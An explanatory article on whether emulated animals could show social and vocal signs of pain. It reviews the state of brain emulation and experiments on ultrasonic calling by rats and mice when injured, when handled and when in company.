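# Social and vocal signs of pain in emulated animals

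## What is a social sign of pain, and why is it a problem for emulated animals?

Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to build a running computer model of a particular animal's nervous system, close enough to the original to reproduce its behaviour. The model needs sensations and a way to act, so it runs in an emulated environment made up of a simulated body and its surroundings. Suppose a laboratory emulates a rat, simulates an injury to one hind paw, and runs the rat alone in a simulated cage, where it makes no sound.

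An emulated rat's silence is hard to interpret. Many rat calls are ultrasonic vocalizations, pitched above about 20 kHz, which is too high for people to hear but audible to other rats. A living rat might also keep quiet if no other rat were near (an audience effect, in which the presence of a possible receiver changes an animal's signalling). The simulated body may have no larynx, or no breath to push through one. The model may lack whatever links injury to calling in a real rat's brain. Or the rat may be in no pain. The reason for the silence matters morally if, as the philosopher Anders Sandberg has argued, people ought to treat an emulated animal as though it could suffer whatever the original could.

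A pain indicator is any measurable sign whose presence or change observers take as evidence of pain. Some indicators don't involve other animals. Social indicators are directed at conspecifics (other animals of the same species) or appear in them. A laboratory that emulates one animal alone may therefore have removed the conditions under which social indicators occur.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damage, or of heat, pressure or chemicals that are about to cause damage. When a paw is injured, for example, specialised nerve endings fire, the spinal cord relays the signal, and the leg may jerk back before the brain is involved. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies nociception. Either can occur without the other. During surgery, an anaesthetised patient's nerve endings keep firing but the patient feels nothing, and people who have lost a hand may still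 feel pain in it. Anyone running an emulation can read its nociception directly, because the computer stores the firing of every modelled neuron as a number. No stored number measures pain, so it has to be inferred from signs, as in a living rat.

### Signals, cues and where the signs appear

Biologists call an act or a structure a signal if it evolved because of its effect on a receiver, whose response evolved along with it. A cue also gives a receiver information, but it did not evolve for that purpose. The carbon dioxide in human breath, for example, is a cue that mosquitoes use to find people. A limp is also a cue. The rat limps to keep its weight off the paw, but a cage mate or a vet can still get information from the limp.

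An injured animal should still limp when it is alone. A call that evolved to warn relatives or bring help uses energy and may attract a predator, so natural selection may well have made it depend on the presence of a listener. If so, a lone rat's silence is weaker evidence against pain than its normal gait would be. Some sounds are hard to classify as cues or signals, though. A squeak forced out by a clenched chest could begin as a cue and become a signal over many generations, once listeners start to respond to it.

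Some social signs of pain, especially calls, come from the suffering animal, while others appear in a companion. To study signs in companions, researchers usually put one animal (the demonstrator) in pain or distress, expose an untreated animal (the bystander) to it, and then test the bystander's sensitivity to painful stimuli. Increased sensitivity, called hyperalgesia, counts as social transfer of pain. This is an odd indicator, because researchers measure it in an animal that nobody has hurt. Company can also reduce an animal's pain, fear or stress, which is called social buffering.

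Suffering animals also direct some behaviour at their own bodies, as when a rat licks a sore paw. Monkeys and apes scratch, groom, touch or bite themselves, and primatologists use these self-directed behaviours as signs of tension or distress. None of these behaviours requires a receiver, but companions may still change how often they happen.

### Alone, with a script, or with a second emulation

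An emulated animal can run alone, with a scripted companion, or with a co-emulated companion. A scripted companion is a simulated animal that follows recordings or written rules and has no emulated brain. A co-emulated companion is a second emulated animal in the same emulated environment.

Social transfer of pain requires a bystander by definition, so it cannot appear in a rat emulated alone, however much the rat suffers. A scripted companion can play the demonstrator, because any change in the emulated rat that watches it is a product of the emulated nervous system. If the scripted animal is the bystander, the test is uninformative, because its paw becomes tender only if a programmer has written a rule to that effect. For an influence to pass from one nervous system to another and back, both animals have to be emulated, which roughly doubles the computing and adds a second animal that may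 be able to suffer.

### How far animal emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a rat. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and defines emulation strictly. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation must match them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably invent a childhood memory when asked about one the diary leaves out.

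They require a minimal brain emulation to have, among other things, a complete and verified wiring diagram (a connectome), connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole populations of neurons respond. No existing model scores well on all of their criteria. Missing neuromodulation and plasticity are serious gaps for pain in particular, because lasting sensitivity after an injury depends on both.

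The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, gave its model a body whose muscles were driven by the neurons, but the body's movements had no effect on the neurons. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and drives 96 muscles, and the simulated worm's only behaviour is zigzagging towards an attractive chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues add that no worm simulation accounts for neuropeptides, a class of molecules that carry some of the signals from injured tissue in mammals.

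Larval zebrafish have around 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so they are convenient to record from. The model with the most developed body, simZFish by Liu and colleagues, has seven body segments, two cameras for eyes and a simplified network in which each unit represents a population of neurons. Both simZFish and a robot built on the same design use sight to hold their position in moving water. Svara and colleagues imaged the entire brain of a five-day-old larva finely enough to see synapses, but larvae start to shoal only at nine or ten days, so even a perfect emulation of that larva might show little social behaviour.

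Emulation of rodents, the source of much of the evidence on social signs of pain, is far behind. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain by volume, with roughly 120,000 neurons. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled some 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex in detail and gave the model films as input. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch, with connections inferred from the shapes of cells rather than traced in a real brain. Its researchers imitated the movement of a whisker by injecting current into the cells that feed the cortex. Both models simulate patches of tissue without a body. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect any foreseeable technique to record every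 neuron in a mouse brain at once, so a mouse emulation would have to predict much of the brain's activity from its structure.

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult female's brain into a running model of more than 127,400 simplified neurons. Its only free parameter was the overall strength of a synapse. The model agreed with experiments on 91 per cent of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. The company Eon Systems then connected it to a virtual body with 87 joints. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a cycle in which events in the virtual world activate identified sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body set the movement, which changes what the fly senses. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

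In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust stimulates its antennae, and then eats. It has taste, smell and touch, as well as a model of the visual system that affects behaviour so little that the company calls it "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent. The account includes no hearing, song or second fly. The only sign described above with any counterpart here is an action directed at the animal's own body. That counterpart is antennal grooming, which is ordinary cleaning and not evidence of pain.

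Parts of a more social emulated fly exist, but in separate projects. Male fruit flies court by vibrating a wing to produce song, and there is now a connectome of the male's brain and nerve cord. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), that map connects hearing, sight and smell to the output for movement. Cowley and colleagues trained a network on 459 courting pairs to predict, from what the male saw, how he would move and which of three kinds of song he would produce. The network simulates singing but does not include a connectome. In a 2024 version of the body that Eon used, a simulated fly with a connectome-based visual system followed another fly. The fly in front only had to be visible, so the task did not require a second emulated brain.

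Hobbyists took up the male fly connectome within days of its formal publication in September 2026 and had it flying in Minecraft and playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Some onlookers worried that people were torturing virtual flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The claim about consciousness is harder to establish. He also points out that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber fly makes little use of what it sees.

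The table gives what the published descriptions report for the most developed models.

| Animal | Body | Hearing | Voice or song | Second animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Soft body, 96 muscles | None | None | None |
| Larval zebrafish | Seven segments, two camera eyes | None | None | None |
| Fruit fly | 87 joints; taste, smell, touch, some sight | Wiring mapped, not in the embodied model | Separate network that predicts male song | Simulated fly to follow, in a separate model |
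| Mouse | None | None | None | None |

### Emulations and trained imitations

The walking in Eon's demonstration comes from controllers trained on examples to imitate how real flies walk, not from the connectome. The brain model only sets how fast the fly walks and when it turns. Other virtual animals are useful models but not emulations, because they use no connectome. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to move a detailed fly body along the recorded walking and flight paths of real flies, and Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) trained a virtual rat to imitate recorded movement.

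Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading the mixture can be. They attached the connectome of a roundworm to the body of a fly, sending signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real flies. The creature walked very realistically, even though a worm has no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons of any kind. The trained network had done all the learning, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. The editors at the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

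People disagree about how far this undermines Eon's fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon has not published enough to rule this out. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". The objection seems stronger against the fly's walking than against its switch into grooming, because the model uses neurons known to trigger grooming in real flies, and Shiu and colleagues had tested that circuit without a body. Even so, Eon Systems says it chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Better anatomical maps may help. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map published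 in June 2026 that traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, which earlier maps left out.

Brunton and colleagues tested only walking, but the same reasoning should apply to calls. With enough recordings of injured rats, a programmer could train a virtual rat to squeal whenever something pinched its paw, even with a worm's connectome in place of a brain. If all the recorded rats had lived in pairs, the virtual rat might keep squealing when it was alone, where a real rat would fall silent. Because it learned to squeal from the recordings, its squeals would be evidence about the recorded rats.

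## Do rats and mice call more when they are in pain?

Experiments on living rats and mice disagree about whether they call more when they are in pain. In a 2024 comparison of five kinds of painful injury, injured rats left alone in a quiet box called less than healthy rats. In a 2010 experiment, mice with damaged nerves called more. Rats also call more when an experimenter squeezes a sore knee, but some healthy rats make much the same calls when a person puts a hand in the cage.

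### Rat calls and their usual reading

Adult rats make two main kinds of ultrasonic call, named after their typical pitch. A 22-kHz call lies between roughly 18 and 32 kHz and keeps an almost constant pitch. The best-known ones last 300 milliseconds or more, and some last over two seconds. A 50-kHz call lies between roughly 35 and 70 kHz, usually lasts 10 to 150 milliseconds and often warbles.

Researchers usually associate 22-kHz calls with bad states and 50-kHz calls with good ones. According to the introduction to *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus* (2026), rats make 22-kHz calls when they meet a predator, lose a fight or get an electric shock to the feet, but also when an unfamiliar human hand touches them gently. They make 50-kHz calls when they play, mate, expect food or are tickled.

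Brudzynski (2021), in *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation*, argues that every ultrasonic call a rat makes expresses emotional arousal, and that this arousal comes from one of two systems that start in the brainstem. One uses the neurotransmitter acetylcholine and produces anxiety and 22-kHz calls. The other uses dopamine and produces pleasure and 50-kHz calls. He holds that a rat cannot be in both states at once.

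A recent discovery complicates the sorting of calls by pitch. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues recorded male rats learning to expect a one-second shock to the feet. Of 84 shocked Wistar rats (a common laboratory strain), 53 made calls as high as a 50-kHz call but nearly as long and steady in pitch as a 22-kHz one. These calls averaged about 42 kHz, and the team named them 44-kHz calls. They came mainly from rats that had received many shocks. Among the 46 rats that received ten, 44-kHz calls made up about 1 per cent of all calls after the first shock and 19.4 per cent after the ninth.

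There is fairly good evidence that rats make 44-kHz calls in unpleasant states, as they do 22-kHz calls. Rats tended to freeze while making them, and every rat in the ten-shock group that made them also made long 22-kHz calls. When the researchers played 44-kHz calls to other rats, the listeners' hearts slowed, as they did for 22-kHz calls, whereas 50-kHz calls sped them up. The listeners' other responses to 44-kHz calls fell between their responses to 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls. Olszyński and colleagues suggest that the higher pitch reflects stronger arousal in the same bad state, though they acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from other emotions, such as anger or despair. They tested only males.

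Earlier researchers probably missed the 44-kHz calls because many sorted calls by pitch alone or left out the frequencies between the two standard bands. This matters for the pain studies because a program that treats every call between 35 and 70 kHz as a 50-kHz call will count a frightened rat's 44-kHz calls as signs of pleasure.

| Call | Pitch | Length | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 22-kHz | 18–32 kHz | 300 ms or more | Predators, defeat, foot shocks |
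| Short 22-kHz | 18–32 kHz | Under 300 ms | Disputed |
| 44-kHz | Above 32 kHz, usually 35–50 kHz | Over 150 ms | Repeated foot shocks |
| 50-kHz | 35–70 kHz | Usually 10–150 ms | Play, mating, food, contact with other rats |

### Injured rats left alone

Short 22-kHz calls ought to interest pain researchers most. A common proposal is that long 22-kHz calls are alarms about external danger, while short ones accompany discomfort when there is no such danger. A rat with a sore paw in an empty box is uncomfortable but faces no external danger, so it should make more short 22-kHz calls and fewer 50-kHz calls than a healthy rat.

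Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats with different origins*, compared healthy male rats with male rats in pain from one of five standard procedures:

- bee venom under the skin of a hind paw
- formalin under the skin of a hind paw
- dilute acetic acid in the abdomen, which causes pain in the internal organs
- complete Freund's adjuvant, a mixture that inflames the paw for days
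- spared nerve injury, in which a surgeon cuts two of the three branches of the main nerve to the leg

Each group had eight rats, and the researchers recorded each rat alone for 30 minutes in a soundproof chamber. They began recording immediately after giving the venom, formalin or acid. They recorded separate groups half an hour and 24 hours after the adjuvant, and 14 and 30 days after the nerve injury, for a total of seven groups in pain.

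The rats in pain generally made fewer 50-kHz calls, as the standard reading predicts, but they also made fewer 22-kHz calls. The difference was largest in the first five minutes, when healthy rats called most. However, thirty days after nerve surgery, 50-kHz calling was normal, although 22-kHz calling was still low. Half an hour after the adjuvant, 50-kHz calling started very low and peaked between the tenth and fifteenth minutes.

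Painkillers prevented or reversed the drop in calling. When the researchers numbed the paw with lidocaine before injecting bee venom or adjuvant, the rats called normally. Lidocaine stops nerves from carrying signals away from the injection site, so the drop must have depended on those signals and not just on the stress of an injection. Gabapentin and amitriptyline, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain, brought the calls of nerve-injured rats back to the normal level. None of the drugs changed how much healthy rats called, so they weren't just making rats noisier.

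Healthy, undisturbed rats routinely made short 22-kHz calls, and rats in pain made fewer of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating these calls as aversive. That seems right for these recordings, and it rules out what had looked like the best candidate for a call that signals pain.

Long 22-kHz calls are no better as a sign of pain. Only 5 of the 88 male rats in the study made any, and all five had painful injuries, one each from the acetic acid group, the two adjuvant groups and the two nerve-injury groups. This is weak evidence of a link, because 62 of the 88 rats were in pain, so five rats picked at random would all come from the injured groups about one time in six. Even if the link is real, the calls would miss most rats in pain, since more than nine in ten of the injured rats made no long calls in half an hour.

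The study also recorded six pairs of healthy male rats. Each pair called about as much in total as a healthy male did alone, and Yu and colleagues infer that company does not determine whether rats make these calls. That inference is uncertain because their detector could not identify which rat in a pair was calling. Each rat may have called half as much as a lone rat, or one may have made all the calls. The same problem affects the six pairs in which one rat had received bee venom. Their totals were normal, although lone rats given bee venom were unusually quiet. The healthy partner may have made the calls, or company may have eased the injured rat's pain.

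The detector also sorted sounds into two preset bands, 18 to 32 kHz and 35 to 70 kHz, so it would have counted most 44-kHz calls as 50-kHz ones. There probably weren't many 44-kHz calls, though, because they are long and a large number of them would have raised the average call length. Calls were about as long as normal or, in three of the groups in pain, shorter.

The meaning of the silence is less clear. The healthy rats had come from cages of four to six, and Brudzynski notes that a rat may make 50-kHz contact calls shortly after it is separated from its companions. The burst of calls in the first five minutes may have been mostly contact calls. If so, pain reduced a social activity, as it reduces other things rats like to do. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann, 2019) gives the example of burrowing, which rats and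 mice do less after surgery and in many other conditions that are probably unpleasant. A drop in calling would then be a sign that something is wrong, but illness or low mood might also cause it. Yu and colleagues recommend it only as a secondary measure in tests of new painkillers.

### Injured mice that called more

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Yu and colleagues reviewed them and found that some teams had recorded more 22-kHz calls after injecting rats with formalin, while others had recorded no change. Several studies of inflamed paws and of nerve damage from diabetes also found no change. Recent studies of facial pain and brain inflammation found fewer calls, as did Yu and colleagues' own study. Yu and colleagues suspect that some of the studies that found no change had short recordings and poor designs, but say that the reasons for the contradictions are unclear.

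The best case for an increase in calling comes from mice. Kurejova, Nattenmüller and colleagues (2010), in *An improved behavioural assay demonstrates that ultrasound vocalizations constitute a reliable indicator*, argued that earlier experiments had mostly measured stress, because teams had restrained their animals, tested several together or put them in an unfamiliar box. Kurejova's team recorded each mouse alone and free to move. They lined the walls with soft silicone so that the microphones would not pick up scrabbling, and an observer excluded periods when the mouse was walking, scratching or rearing against the wall. They also let some of the mice get used to the chamber, in three 15-minute visits the day before a test and for ten minutes just before recording.

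The result depended on whether the mice had visited the test chamber beforehand. Among mice that had not, nerve-injured animals called no more than animals that had a sham operation, which leaves the nerves intact. Both groups seem to have been reacting to the unfamiliar chamber. Among mice that had visited it, the sham-operated ones called less than they had before surgery, and the nerve-injured ones called more during the second, third and fourth weeks. Each of these groups had only five mice.

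In a second experiment, with nine mice in a group, the researchers injected tumour cells into the heel bone to cause bone cancer. Calling doubled within seven days and reached two and a half times its original rate by day 12. Fentanyl, a strong opioid, brought the rate down to that of sham-treated mice, and gabapentin did the same for the nerve-injured mice. Kurejova and colleagues take the calls as a reliable correlate of ongoing pain, which persists when nothing is touching the injury. After nerve injury, the extra calling stopped by the sixth week, but the paw stayed abnormally sensitive to touch for at least eight weeks. The researchers infer that the ongoing pain ended before the sensitivity did.

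That inference only works if the calls track ongoing pain, which is the question here. The drug results support this, but an opioid might make a mouse call less for reasons other than pain relief. The paper reports no test of either drug in healthy mice to check for this, though Yu and colleagues did run such a test in rats.

In both studies, researchers cut the same two branches of the same nerve and found that gabapentin returned calling to normal, but this meant an increase in the injured rats and a decrease in the injured mice. The studies differed in species and in how familiar the animals were with the chamber. Yu and colleagues describe no practice visits, and their healthy rats called most when the chamber was newest. The studies also differed in how they treated movement. Kurejova and colleagues warn that rodents can produce ultrasound as a by-product of moving about, and a healthy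 rat exploring a new box rustles and sniffs. If Yu's detector counted some of these sounds, injured rats may have seemed quieter partly because they kept still. Nobody has yet run both protocols on both species, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

Both sets of experiments indicate that a count of calls means little without a baseline from healthy animals in the same chamber, with the same experience of it. Neither team discusses emulation, but the same should be true of emulated animals. A researcher could also run one emulated rat twice from the same starting state, with and without the simulated injury, and compare the calls directly. With living animals, researchers can only compare different individuals or different days.

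### Calls in response to a pinch

Researchers can also provoke calls. Presto, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Fear Extinction-Based Inter-Individual and Sex Differences in Pain-Related Vocalizations*, gave rats arthritis in one knee by injecting it with kaolin and carrageenan. Six hours later they squeezed the knee for ten seconds with force-measuring forceps, hard enough to hurt, and recorded each rat for a minute. They measured how long it made audible sounds and how long it made ultrasonic ones between 21 and 29 kHz. Arthritic rats of both sexes made both kinds of sound for longer than untreated rats that got the same squeeze.

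This result fits common sense much better than the silence of Yu's rats, but it measures something different. The untreated rats show how much a rat calls when forceps squeeze a healthy knee, so the extra calling in arthritic rats is evidence of hyperalgesia. It doesn't show how the arthritic rats felt in the hours before the test.

Yu and colleagues explain the contrast by analogy with human patients. Someone with a painful injury tends to talk less and withdraw from company, but will cry out if another person presses on the wound. An injured rat could likewise be quieter than a healthy one most of the time, but louder when somebody squeezes its knee. To explain the silence, they also cite Brudzynski's proposal that a calling rat stops making ultrasonic calls when it feels acute pain, probably because it is so anxious. This is hard to reconcile with his view that anxiety produces 22-kHz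 calls. Perhaps moderate anxiety makes a rat call and extreme anxiety silences it, but then we would need a separate measure of the rat's anxiety to learn much from either its calls or its silence.

The analogy with patients seems the more useful of the two because it doesn't require pain to always affect calling in the same way. Undisturbed rats call for many reasons, such as keeping in touch with other rats, and pain can suppress those activities. A squeeze interrupts whatever the rat was doing and provokes an immediate reaction. The same injury can therefore make a rat call less when undisturbed and more when squeezed.

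Calls and reflexes also come apart. Five weeks before the arthritis test, Presto and colleagues had taught their rats to fear a noise that came with a foot shock, and had then played the noise repeatedly without shocks. Some rats soon stopped freezing and others took much longer. Among the arthritic females, the slow learners made ultrasonic calls for longer than the quick ones when the forceps closed. Yet the two groups pulled the leg away at about the same force. In rats with nerve injuries, too, females called more than males and the slow females more than the quick ones, again with no difference in the withdrawal reflex. (This is a reason to doubt whether Yu and colleagues could safely injure males only. They did so because healthy males and females called about equally, which doesn't show that injured ones would.)

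Presto and colleagues treat ultrasonic calls as a measure of the emotional side of pain, which measuring a reflex organised largely in the spinal cord would miss. That interpretation is plausible, but the calls could also reflect fear of the forceps, since the rats that called longest had been the slowest to lose an earlier fear.

In a later experiment from the same laboratory, a change in the brain lengthened the calls that a pinch evoked from rats with uninjured paws. Mazzitelli, Presto and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-specific lateralization of the effects of exogenously-induced neuroimmune activation in the amygdala*, injected healthy rats with one of two substances that provoke an immune reaction. The injection went into the left or right amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps give events their emotional weight. Three days later, females given one of the substances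 in the left amygdala made longer ultrasonic calls when either hind paw was painfully pinched. The other substance, in the right amygdala, made the paws more sensitive to touch but did not lengthen the calls. Each group had only seven rats, so any single comparison should be treated with caution.

This suggests that an emulated rat with a well-modeled spinal cord and a crudely modeled amygdala might withdraw its paw exactly as the original rat did but call quite differently, though the researchers don't say so.

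### Calls without pain

In all of the pinch experiments, a person holds the forceps, and a hand alone can make some rats call. Hwang, Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction of gloved hand to cage induces 22-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations*, put each rat alone in a test cage, waited a minute, and then, without hurting the rat, held a gloved hand still in front of its face for 15 seconds.

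Five of 14 male Sprague-Dawley rats (another common laboratory strain) responded with 22-kHz calls (36 per cent), as did 6 of 48 male Wistar Han rats (about 13 per cent). The callers started within about five to eight seconds on average and made about 20 to 30 calls while the hand was there. Their calls averaged well over half a second, and they kept calling after the hand had gone. None of the 51 female Wistar Han rats made 22-kHz calls. Many of the females made 50-kHz calls instead, and they touched the glove more often than the males did.

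These results can be compared with Yu's, since both studies used male Sprague-Dawley rats about eight weeks old. With a hand in the cage, 5 of 14 rats made 22-kHz calls in 15 seconds, and the calls' average length suggests that most were long. After painful injuries, 5 of 56 lone rats made long 22-kHz calls in 30 minutes. The laboratories, equipment and exact definitions differed, so the comparison is rough, but on this evidence a long 22-kHz call is a better sign of a hand in the cage than of an injury.

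It is unclear what the callers were reacting to. Two of them had retinas that barely responded to light, so they may not have seen the hand at all and may have reacted to its smell or a slight movement of air. Hwang and colleagues found no difference in the stress hormone corticosterone between rats that called and rats that did not, but they took the blood 20 days later, and a rat's resting hormone level is weak evidence of how it felt when the hand appeared.

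The foot-shock experiments support the same conclusion. Olszyński and colleagues gave 46 rats ten shocks each, and 41 of them made long 22-kHz calls, a far higher proportion than among Yu's injured rats. The shocks certainly hurt, but each lasted only a second, and the rats called between shocks, most of all after the third, when they had good reason to expect another. Yu's rats were probably in pain for much longer, but nothing in the box threatened them.

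All this fits Brudzynski's view that 22-kHz calls express anxiety. On that view, pain leads to the calls only by making the rat anxious, so a rat that is in pain but not anxious has no reason to make them. The review *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment; the Importance of Translatability and Bidirectional Research* raises related objections, noting that human handling, stress and the anticipation of something bad can all set off alarm calls, and that ultrasonic calling is closely tied to sniffing.

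Evoked calls can still be useful, but they need a control like Presto's untreated rats, which were exposed to the same person and forceps as the arthritic ones. Handling alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups. If an emulated rat made 22-kHz calls after a simulated injury, the natural next step would be to repeat the run without the injury but with everything else the same, including any simulated hand.

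Hwang and colleagues were not writing about emulation, but their gloved-hand results raise a problem specific to it, because an emulation copies one particular animal. Nine of the 14 Sprague-Dawley males and all of the females made no 22-kHz calls at the hand. If a laboratory emulated one of those females, the absence of 22-kHz calls in that test would be accurate. The effects of strain and sex don't combine simply, either. Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which 62 per cent of males of Wistar Han background made 22-kHz calls during fear conditioning, against 28 per cent of females, and another in which female Long-Evans rats called more than males when they met a cat. It would be sensible to record the original animal's calls in several situations before scanning its brain, so that the emulation's calls can be compared with them.

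### Why mouse calls are harder to read

Rat calls can be roughly divided into good and bad, though the division is open to argument. Male mice sing to females, females call in social encounters, and pups make distress calls, but Jirkof and colleagues report that nobody has found a frequency or pattern that clearly separates good states from bad in mice. They cite research on killing methods as an example. Researchers have used ultrasonic calls to show that rats suffer when carbon dioxide gradually fills a chamber to kill them, but when researchers tested several inhaled agents for killing mice, they detected no call that indicated distress.

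The same call frequency can mean different things in rats and mice. Kurejova and colleagues set their detectors to 37 and 50 kHz and avoided 22 kHz because it is associated with alarm. More calling at 50 kHz would normally suggest that a rat was enjoying itself, but their mice called more at 50 kHz when they had bone cancer. The calls themselves did not identify pain, so the researchers inferred it from the rise in calling after the injury and the fall after a painkiller.

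Mice in sudden pain are easier to hear, so recording ultrasound may be unnecessary. In *Pain-stimulated ultrasound vocalizations and their impact on pain response in mice*, Kasai, Ukai and colleagues (2025) restrained a mouse, clamped its tail with an artery clip, and recorded cries that extended above 20 kHz. They wanted to play the ultrasonic part to other mice, and did not compare the number of calls with that of unhurt mice. A loud squeal contains overtones, some of them too high for people to hear, so ultrasound recorded during a squeal need not be a separate call. An earlier experiment by Williams and co-workers supports this. According to Jirkof and colleagues, it found that when technicians cut the tips of mice's tails for genetic tests, ultrasonic recordings added no information to the audible squeaks.

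## Do rats and mice need a listener in order to call?

A rat doesn't need another rat in the room to call. Hwang and colleagues tested each of their rats alone, and some still made 22-kHz calls at a gloved hand. Brudzynski describes a rat that was sitting quietly in its cage when it suddenly started making 22-kHz calls, with no trigger that observers could detect. The evidence is mixed on whether company makes rats call more. Experiments with a cat and with cat fur suggest that it does, but an experiment with foot shocks found that it doesn't.

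### A cat and a burrow

The best-known evidence for an audience effect in rats dates from 1991. Researchers put groups of three male and two female rats in a visible burrow system, which has tunnels and an open area, then presented a cat in the open area. The rats fled into the burrows and made many calls of 18 to 24 kHz while the cat was there and for 30 minutes afterwards. A stuffed toy cat had no comparable effect.

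When the researchers exposed rats to a cat one at a time, in an open area of similar size, the rats hardly called. The researchers also tested lone rats in an apparatus with an escape chamber, in case the first rats had kept quiet because they had nowhere to hide. Those rats made no ultrasonic calls at all. The researchers concluded that familiar companions greatly increase calling around a predator and that the calls may be alarm cries. *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females in Rodent Tests*, a later review, gives the same reason for thinking that the calls warn other rats.

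Having more rats to make calls can't explain this result, because five rats that each called as little as a lone rat would still make very few calls. But the groups also differed from the lone rats in other ways. They had a whole burrow system, while the lone rats had at most one chamber, and they included females, which, according to the review, make longer and more frequent 22-kHz calls than males.

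### Foot shocks, with and without company

If 22-kHz calls are warnings, a frightened rat should make more of them when it has another rat to warn. Wöhr and Schwarting (2008), in *Ultrasonic calling during fear conditioning in the rat*, tested this prediction with fear conditioning, in which a rat learns to expect a foot shock. Some rats were conditioned alone, some beside an anaesthetised rat and some beside an active one.

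If anything, the rats with companions called slightly less, and the calls had similar characteristics in all three conditions. Wöhr and Schwarting say their findings don't support the idea that rats call to warn others.

Confusion about which rat was calling probably doesn't explain this. An anaesthetised rat would not have called, so the calls in that condition presumably came from its partner. An active companion might have called, but if the microphone had picked up its calls, company would have seemed to increase calling.

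Social buffering could explain why the rats called slightly less in company. *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* cites earlier work in which rats showed less conditioned fear when with a companion, especially one that had never been shocked. The companion's smell may be enough to have this effect. In *Alarm pheromone does not modulate 22-kHz calls in male rats*, researchers taught rats to fear a sound and a place, then exposed them to odours from other rats the next day before testing them again. An alarm pheromone did not increase their 22-kHz calls. The control odour, which came from the neck region of donor rats, unexpectedly reduced both the calls and the time the tested rats spent freezing. An anaesthetised rat might therefore calm a neighbour by its smell alone.

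### Cat fur and the number of rats

*Conspecific presence facilitates 22-kHz ultrasonic calls in male rats* (2025) describes another predator experiment, with a tidier design. Researchers tested 90 young male Wistar rats, 17 of them alone, 28 in pairs and 45 in trios. The pairs and trios were cage mates. Every test used the same kind of chamber, 80 by 44 centimetres, with a small box at one end where the rats could hide.

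Each rat or group spent 20 minutes in the chamber on three consecutive days. The first day let the rats get used to it. On the second, the researchers put a gram of cat fur, warmed to a cat's body temperature to strengthen its smell, in a dish at the end opposite the box. On the third, they left the dish empty to see whether the rats had learned to fear the chamber itself. The fur made the rats hide and make 22-kHz calls, "especially in social groups", but the chamber without the fur did not.

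The abstract doesn't say whether this increase remains after dividing the calls by the number of rats. It should matter a great deal, because the researchers recorded calls per chamber, and three rats that ignored one another would make three times as many calls on average as one. The published data files include the number of animals in each chamber as an "offset to normalize the data". In a standard model of counts, an offset works like this:

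log(expected calls in a chamber) = log(number of rats) + effect of company

Company increases calling only if a trio makes more than three times as many calls as a lone rat. The researchers evidently had correcting for group size in mind, but without a figure per rat, the experiment is weaker evidence for an audience effect than the paper's title suggests.

The correction also works only for the average number of calls, not for the share of chambers in which at least one rat called. In the gloved-hand experiment, 36 per cent of the Sprague-Dawley males made 22-kHz calls. If rats like these had no influence on one another, about 73 per cent of trios would still contain at least one caller.

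Even if each rat did call more in company, it might not have been calling for an audience, because the rats could have been triggering one another's calls. There is some evidence that this can happen. *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* reports that recorded squeaks made rats that had been shocked before produce 22-kHz calls. In other experiments, dividing the number of calls by the number of rats would be a mistake. In *Observational Fear Learning in Rats*, one rat watched a frightened demonstrator, and only the demonstrators made 22-kHz calls, with one exception. Dividing by two would halve the apparent calling rate just because a quiet rat was present.

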